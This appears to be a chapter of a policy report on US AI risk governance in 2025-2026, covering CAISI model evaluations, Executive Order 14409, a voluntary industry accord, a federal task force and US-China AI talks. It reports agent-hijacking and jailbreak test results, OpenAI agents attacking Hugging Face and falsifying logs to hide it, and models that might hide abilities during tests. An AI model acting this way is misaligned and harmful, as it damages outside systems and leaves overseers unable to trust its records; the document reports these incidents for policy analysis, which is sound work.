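Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published four evaluations of Chinese models, with American models for comparison. Its focus on Chinese models followed the Action Plan.

For the first, CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The testers also tried to hijack agents by feeding them malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

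When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This is relevant to the red line on weapons because a model that rarely refuses does little to stop someone who wants a pathogen. The result doesn't show whether the model's answers would have helped that person.

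Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI had also counted how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives, and did so again in December for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from China's Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and with 7 percent in English. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, it scored 40 percent, compared with 73.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.

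CAISI's third evaluation, published on 1 May 2026, concerned DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own figures put it about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI used different benchmarks, some of them not public, and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) also explains how the centre combined the results, with a method that educational researchers developed for exams. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

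p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. CAISI then looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the actual results. On the resulting scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds.

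Scores like these rank models against one another, which suits an office that has to report on the race with China. But a red line needs a fixed threshold, which a ranking doesn't provide. A model eight months behind the leaders could still be over the line if the leaders crossed it a year ago.

The news site The Decoder also questioned the ranking in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suggesting that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and pointing out that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's chart showed a widening one. Part of the difference may come from how each group measures the gap, since CAISI itself described the American lead as usually about eight months. CAISI had also chosen its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. This looks more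 like ordinary measurement than propaganda, though Lutnick's comments on the first evaluation make the suspicion understandable.

The test closest to a Beijing red line came in July. CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examined the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. In earlier tests, the two best had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

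The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, if someone tells it to and gives it initial access to the network. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds that the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would trigger an alarm. The testers also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are active in the public versions.

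These results don't show whether any model has crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks, because the testers measured steps in an attack, not the damage a real attack would do. But they suggest that the American models were closer to the line than the Chinese model the report was about. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 by 27 July, four days after the two institutes published their findings, and neither institute could stop it.

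### Agreements and the halt in publication

CAISI's work on American models is mostly out of public view. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. NIST had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards, so that testers can see what the models can do without them. Experts from other agencies can take part through the taskforce the old institute set up in 2024.

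At the same time, the centre had a related project with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Such methods could be useful for red lines because companies are reluctant to show outsiders their models, and rival governments are even more reluctant.

The 5 May announcement soon disappeared from the official website. White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article based on unnamed sources. After Trump signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments while the government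 put the order into effect. Some officials complained that the order, which set up a classified testing scheme, gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. They saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to take control of model testing.

CAISI continued to test models internally. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helps to make a pathogen could help someone make one. But the centre could publish a result without those details, as it did for Kimi K3 in July. That report appeared after the June order, so the halt was not total. Officials may have allowed it because the model was Chinese or because the British were partners, but neither government has given a reason.

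In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. So if CAISI finds that an American model is close to a red line, outside scientists may never hear of it, and they cannot check the government's conclusion or use it to persuade other countries.

### Directors, staff and money

In April 2026 CAISI hired Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, as director. The White House forced him out after four days, a decision that Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent director since. The director of NIST, who was Arvind Raman in August, serves as acting director while also running the rest of NIST.

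The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. It puts British funding at almost six times that amount. Both accounts imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million. Britain's AISI also has more than three times as many staff, although most of the companies it studies are American.

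CAISI lacks people and money more than skill. Its head of AI safety in July was Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work (research on making models pursue their developers' aims) at OpenAI. Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the best in Washington. Still, the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for their newest models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, because companies might leave out findings that the US government wants to keep confidential.

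The centre also had little influence on important decisions. It appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it, but Transformer reports that advisers close to the president fought over the decision and that the tests barely affected it. Even a larger CAISI might have had as little influence, because no law required anyone to consider its test results.

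### A second name and an informal line to the White House

In September 2026 NIST adopted "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, was retitled *Super intelligence* by 30 September. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The administration sets no technical threshold for super intelligence, so the new name doesn't limit the centre to more advanced systems than before.

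A change in who the centre answers to could matter more. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office that the article does not name. The details are uncertain because the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Supporters of closer ties argue that they could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. The Mythos episode gives them some evidence, because the people who decided that case were close to the president and the testers were not. A tester who can brief the White House directly might stop a dangerous release that a report to the Commerce Department would not. A more direct route could also help scientists who want to bring a draft red line to the president's attention.

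Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argues that the administration is treating model safety as a matter of security and secrecy, and that it should explain such decisions in public. Much of the independence that critics want to protect was gone before the new arrangement, because White House officials had removed a director, taken down an announcement and stopped publications. Informal reporting could still make things worse, because outsiders would find it harder to know who asked for a test or changed its conclusions.

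The second reading is better supported, because the interference has happened, whereas the extra money and influence are still only hoped for. None of the leaders Trump named in October for his Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, came from Commerce or NIST. The centre may still gain influence, which would be valuable if the president used its results to stop a dangerous model. That influence would be less useful for an international red line, because other governments would have to believe the centre's findings, and a Chinese official has little reason to trust a test whose results the White House can edit.

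### What a scientist could expect today

The centre has no permanent director to receive a scientist's draft red line, but scientists can join some of its technical work. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre asked on 24 November for public comment on a draft about evaluating "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they could manage without it. Applying the word "substantially" in the Beijing weapons line requires the same comparison, so a scientist could propose a definition of the word as a comment on methods, without asking the administration to endorse a red line.

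The NIST AI Consortium offers a slower route. NIST founded it in 2024 alongside the old institute to gather advice from companies, universities and others, and it grew to about 280 members. In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name too and invited new applicants. The consortium has six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security and one on evaluation methods. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026), organisations can apply if they have expertise, products, data or models to contribute, and NIST will probably review applications twice a year. An individual scientist would need to apply through a university or institute. A dialogue with Chinese members would fit awkwardly, because the consortium also promotes American AI.

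Membership may not achieve much. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so it is hard to tell whether members' advice has changed anything.

The scientist would get the most help from the centre on the lines about weapons and cyberattacks, because it has relevant experience, access to unreleased models and, for cyberattacks, a published test that could be the start of a threshold. A draft would be more useful to the centre's staff if it specified how often a model must complete a simulated attack to cross the line, against what defences and with how much human help. Otherwise the staff would have to set the line themselves.

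For power seeking and most forms of deception, a scientist would first have to suggest a test and explain why it belongs under national security. The science is also less mature. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of a new paper on evaluating AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods looked only at an agent's final answer, and that testers can miss huge mistakes unless they examine every step. An agent may book the right flight but do something unauthorised along the way. Tests for power seeking would need a record of each step, and there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

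If the centre adopted a threshold, its staff could tell the developer and other agencies that a model had crossed it. They could not order the developer to withhold the model, and the White House might not let them publish the result. If a foreign government then made the same threshold binding on American companies, the centre's 2025 mandate could require its staff to argue against it.

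## The federal measures of 2026: testing, a voluntary accord and a task force

While CAISI was losing directors and most of its freedom to publish, other parts of the executive branch resumed work on the dangers of frontier models. They presented them as cybersecurity and national security issues, and gave most of the work to officials outside NIST.

Two developments prompted the federal measures. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated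 Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own models that month.

Trump took his first measure in June, before the Hugging Face attack, so he was responding to the hacking that models could do for people. His September and October measures followed the agents' break-ins.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. In it, he repeats his complaint about "overly burdensome regulation" but accepts that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq, 2026), a legal analysis, calls this a notable departure for his administration and attributes it to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

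The signed order is milder than its drafts. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft would have made government vetting mandatory, and in May Trump rejected a version that gave the government 90 days with each model.

The final version gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, in effect secret tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The three are the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cyber agency, CISA). They had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through NIST). NIST therefore has only an advisory role in the tests, and the order does not mention CAISI.

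The tests identify "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities are above a threshold, regardless of how much computing power went into them. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to particular models, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy paper from a US nonprofit, assumes both and objects that nobody outside the government would catch a mistake.

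A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is above the threshold. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. That limited release may come well before the public one. Because the limit is "up to" 30 days, a developer could offer only a few days and still comply. Trump did not specify what testers should do with the model during that time, or what should happen if they find something alarming.

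Trusted partners get a model early to help them secure critical infrastructure. Anthropic had already released Mythos this way in April, to selected partners who could strengthen their defences before attackers got similar tools. In effect, Trump adopted Anthropic's practice, added a step in which the government gets access before the partners, and invited other developers to follow it.

Much of the rest of the order concerns cyber defence. Trump told CISA to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA, which the think tank IAPS describes as a hub for coordinating the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Gold Eagle, a group the administration launched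 in July, appears to be that clearinghouse. Verdict reports that it will organise joint responses by government and industry and share information about flaws found by advanced AI systems.

Under the Beijing line, no AI system should be able to mount a ruinous cyberattack on its own, whereas the administration accepts that such systems will exist and wants American defenders to have them first. There is a reasonable case for the administration's approach, because the Beijing line depends on how much damage a system can do, and a model that could have ruined a bank in April might do little once the bank has repaired its software. But a community bank would have to keep up with every new model, and missing a single flaw could leave it open to attack.

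### If a company declines

The order contains no penalty for staying out, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a new model. A company that never submits its model may avoid the "covered" label, at least until the NSA can test the public version.

Mondaq's analysis suggests that taking part could still be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refused would risk damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. The administration has shown that it can hurt a developer by other means. Shortly before the Mythos preview, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the Commerce Department later imposed export controls on Mythos.

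Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that involving the government in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. This kind of pressure is a poor way to enforce a red line because it depends partly on a company's relationship with the president. The government could ignore a violation by a company it favours or punish another company over a harmless model.

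The order's firmest enforcement measure is criminal prosecution. Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally, including people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. This restricts how people use AI rather than what AI systems are capable of. It is poorly suited to the summer's incidents, because the federal hacking law mostly covers intentional break-ins, and a company whose agents attack an outsider during a test can reply that nobody there intended it.

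### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House would not reveal who had seen the framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that officials planned to discuss it with companies the day after the announcement.

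*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of frontier models' offensive cyber capabilities before wider release. This description is consistent with the June order but adds little to it. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not released the framework, and there is no sign that it has done so since.

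The order required secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. Such a framework would normally specify whom a developer should contact, what access to give and how the government will protect the developer's secrets. Publishing those details would not obviously help a hacker. Because the administration has withheld the framework, outsiders cannot check whether it contains commitments that the order lacks, such as a promise to delay a release after a bad result. They also can't tell whether any company has used it.

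The Federation of American Scientists' paper proposes two fixes. First, the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and existing contracts with the relevant agencies, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The government would still make the final decision. Second, NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so that a hospital or power company could find out whether it qualifies.

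The paper acknowledges that an extra assessor would require more time and money. If the assessor had to finish within the same 30 days, it could do little more than check the NSA's methods. Still, this would let some scientists outside the government examine the threshold. Those with security clearances at the research centres would benefit most. Members of a dialogue that includes Chinese participants could not see the tests under either arrangement.

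### How close the threshold comes to a red line

The NSA's threshold resembles a red line. It concerns what a model can do, whatever its owner intends, and officials can set it in advance and apply it before release. The scientists in Beijing asked for ways to make their red lines testable, and the NSA has presumably had to do this for hacking.

CAISI's published test shows how such a threshold could work. The NSA's real threshold is secret, but suppose it covered any model that completed the 32-step simulated attack in at least half of its attempts. That would include the two best American models but not Kimi K3. If such a threshold were public, developers would know whether their models were covered, and scientists could argue about whether it was too high.

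The main difference is that the developer of a model above the threshold gives the government access for a few weeks and may then release the model whatever the testers find. This makes the threshold much more like the early-warning levels in the Venice statement than like a red line, though unlike those levels it doesn't require the developer to submit a safety case. The order sets no second, higher level at which release must stop, so a model far above the threshold is treated the same as one that barely reaches it.

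The order also covers only one of the five Beijing subjects, cyberattacks. A cyber test could give some warning about self-replication, since a model that can break into other computers has much of what it needs to copy itself onto them, but testers would have to look for copying specifically. The classified tests wouldn't show whether a model helps people make a pathogen, seeks power or misleads its designers.

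Some of the secrecy is sensible. If developers knew the tasks, they could train their models to do well or badly on them, and a detailed list would show attackers which skills the NSA fears most. A model that hides its abilities during tests would also be less likely to recognise one it had never encountered. But the NSA could keep the tasks secret and still describe the threshold in general terms, much as CAISI and its British partner described their simulation. Without such a description, nobody outside the government would notice if the NSA raised the threshold as a favoured company's model approached it.

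### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of leading technology companies and announced a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The commitments include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

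The accord covers more kinds of danger than the June order could, because auditors can examine more than cyber capabilities. With good access, they could check whether a company keeps control of the agents it is testing, which was the problem in July. Much depends on what the auditors may see, who chooses them and whether they may publish their findings. A board committee may also be useful because directors can question a release that managers want, but the directors owe their positions to the same company.

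The Venice proposal also relies on independent auditors, but backs them with a public authority. Under the accord, the companies police themselves, and a company can legally release a model even if an auditor reports that the model can hack on its own.

The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might pursue a signatory that advertised outside audits it had never commissioned. But it would be punishing the false claim, and the dangerous model could stay on the market.

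The administration regards self-policing as the right arrangement, not just a first step. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped write the classified benchmark, told Axios in October that people at the laboratories "have to accept responsibility". According to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, he also called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful. The strongest argument for giving the companies first responsibility is that they know their models best. But they also have the most reason to interpret a voluntary commitment loosely when a rival is about to release a similar model.

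### A new word for AI

On the day of the accord, Trump also issued Executive Order 14434, directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains that the change applies to official communications, websites and documents other than statutes, but that agencies don't have to alter existing regulations, contracts or grants.

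In October the Marine Corps told its personnel that the new term, "super intelligence" (SI), means the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, and that rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use stay the same (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office and gave it a new logo and web address, but the office's programmes continued as before. Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026).

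Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and some of the most serious worries about loss of control concern such systems. Federal usage of "super intelligence" now includes even a program that sorts mail, so an official could read a proposal to prohibit superintelligence as a proposal to prohibit AI. Anyone drafting a red line would do better to describe the capability, for example "copies itself to outside computers without approval", instead of using the word.

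Trump dislikes talk of AI safety, so a proposal about controlling "super intelligence" may have a small political advantage because it uses his own term. His officials have mostly used the term to describe American strength. Cameron Stanley, the head of the renamed Pentagon office, spoke of "decisive military superiority across every domain".

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on superintelligence, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. The other leaders named were FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

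The White House released few details, so most of what outsiders know about the group comes from press reports of its charter. Vance, Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. None of the people named in these reports is an AI scientist, though the published lists may be incomplete.

The task force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report would be due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Its subjects include AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It will also look at biosecurity and at dangers to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. Two of the Beijing lines,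 on weapons and cyberattacks, fit easily into that list. The others fit less clearly, although a system that escaped its operators' control could damage any of these services.

Incident reporting may be the most useful item for the other lines. The charter reportedly includes the question of whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about hacking, security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement could give officials a record of what agents had done without permission, though it would not prohibit anything. That record would help scientists show that loss of control is one of the "demonstrable risks" that Lutnick wanted CAISI to study.

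It is uncertain how far the task force will go. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that it would leave managing risk mainly to industry, and the charter reportedly asks for improvements under "existing authorities", which might not be enough to create a general reporting duty. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* quotes Clayton's own priority: "The risk of not being first is high." He argued that being first would make the United States better able to deal with the dangers. This is the race argument again, and it leaves open when the leader would be far enough ahead to slow down.

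Clayton also expects "mechanisms developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries", and has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve as models. Following these models could mean stronger regulation than the administration wants, because the SEC can penalise a company that misleads its investors and the Federal Reserve can restrict a bank that manages its risks badly. Companies take the two regulators seriously because of these powers, which Clayton would leave out if he copied only the consultations.

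Democrats have criticised the task force for lacking any such power. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or publicity. Their criticism is fair for now, but a group that can only make recommendations may still help bring about a law. Trump may also extend the work past 120 days or make it more permanent by transferring it to an agency.

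Trump said the group would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, but he did not list scientists. The organisers of a dialogue might present themselves as a public interest group, and a researcher employed by an AI company might be heard through the company. Neither route would put a red line on the agenda as an independent scientific finding, and the second would give control over how it is presented to a company it is meant to restrain.

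Trump originally told the task force to report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Boston 25 News' *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff* (2026) reported that he announced the change three days after the midterm elections. Miller took over on 9 November, according to Boston 25 News' *Susie Wiles, Chief of Staff to leave White House* (2026). The administration hasn't said publicly whether the task force now reports to Miller, but it probably does if the role belongs to the office and not to Wiles. Whoever writes the classified benchmark must also consult the chief of staff, among other officials, so Miller has some influence over both the testing and the policy review. He is known mainly for immigration policy, so his attitude to either is hard to predict.

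### The measures and the four functions

The table applies the four functions of a government counterpart to each measure.

| Measure | Receive a proposal | Measure a model | Enforce a limit | Negotiate abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | No public route for outside scientists | Yes, for cyber capabilities, if the developer takes part | Only against people who use AI to commit crimes | No |
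| White House Accord | No | Outside auditors may do so for the companies | No | No |
| Executive Order 14434 | No | No | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Possibly, through a public interest group or a company | No, but it may recommend standards | No, but it may recommend a reporting duty | No such task reported |

Measurement has gained the most, because the NSA probably knows more about real cyberattacks than any civilian tester and the president has given it a standing instruction to examine models for this danger. But the gain depends on developers' cooperation, which they can refuse, and the results will mostly stay inside the government. CAISI's 2024 predecessor had less expertise in attacks but could publish what it found.

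The last column is empty because the administration has kept its diplomacy separate, including the incident channel it agreed with China in September. A secret threshold would be hard to use in such talks because American diplomats would have to ask China to keep its models below a limit they could not describe.

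## The US-China talks on AI risk

In 2026 the Trump administration, which opposes global rules for AI, began official talks with China about the dangers of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks for the United States. By early December the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent also reported a spoken understanding between the presidents on military decisions. Neither government had announced a limit on the capabilities of AI systems.

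### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May, a month after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release. That week Bessent told CNBC that Washington and Beijing would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". China's foreign ministry confirmed a few days later that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The Biden administration also held official AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024, but they achieved little.

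Bessent attributed the new talks to American strength, saying he did not think they would be happening if China were leading the race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to start from American practices and values and "roll those out to the world". Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators instead claimed Washington asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July. Each explanation flatters the side that offers it, so neither is good evidence of why the talks began.

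The first round took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that follow-up work would also go through the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This lets senior officials who can speak directly to their presidents discuss AI risk. But a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks, or one side could use the AI talks as a bargaining chip. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested handling difficult subjects such as chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

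Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. He and Trump agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected them to take place by November. The governments also promised to work faster on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

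An agreement to "exchange views" does not commit either country to a result. The presidents also differed in how seriously they took AI risk. Xi insisted that the technology must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a Manila Times report.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

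On 10 November Bessent described his plans for the talks in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. He also expected them to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He told the audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

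Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account in Global Times (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI. Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*) that the leaders had announced no major breakthrough. At the time of that report, the United States had not yet published its own summary.

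The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to conventional war. It is also a red line, though on a use of AI rather than a capability.

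The evidence for the agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Xi's public remarks about human control are compatible with Bessent's account but much more general.

The scope is also uncertain. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone's choice of target, whereas "major military actions" might cover only the order to start an operation. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision but may not catch mistakes. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned that without clear limits commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed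 to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### The November round

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the 27th as the date. Their teams had been working out the agenda and participants, partly online. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had chaired the September round, but there is no reliable information about who, if anyone, attended in November. Three days before the planned date, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, described the round as upcoming.

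The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen could have served as the exchange promised for November, since Bessent had announced that it would advance the dialogue. But two presidents at a summit are unlikely to have compared testing methods or settled what counts as an incident, because those details require a working meeting.

Trump and Xi planned to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. By early December, the summit had made no known contribution to the AI talks.

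### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and enter a hospital's network in Shanghai. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP preview in the Straits Times, quotes him as saying that a hotline could be a step in the right direction.

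Washington could warn Beijing about an AI incident only if it knew the incident had happened. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal reporting requirement, and the Super Intelligence Force has yet to report on whether to create one. It is unclear whether Chinese laboratories face an equivalent requirement. Even a company that wants to report an incident may be slow to notice it if AI agents hide their activity, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do by falsifying logs.

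The governments would then need a threshold for warning each other. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an OpenAI agent breached a Chinese government health data portal, as one did in Australia, Triolo's trigger would require a warning even if the agent did no damage, but Chan's might not.

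Bessent's word "serious" could mean either a low or a high threshold for giving notice. A low threshold would be more useful for preventing a crisis, because warnings would arrive before anyone knew how much harm would follow. But it would also produce more false alarms, and each notice would give a rival some information about a company's systems.

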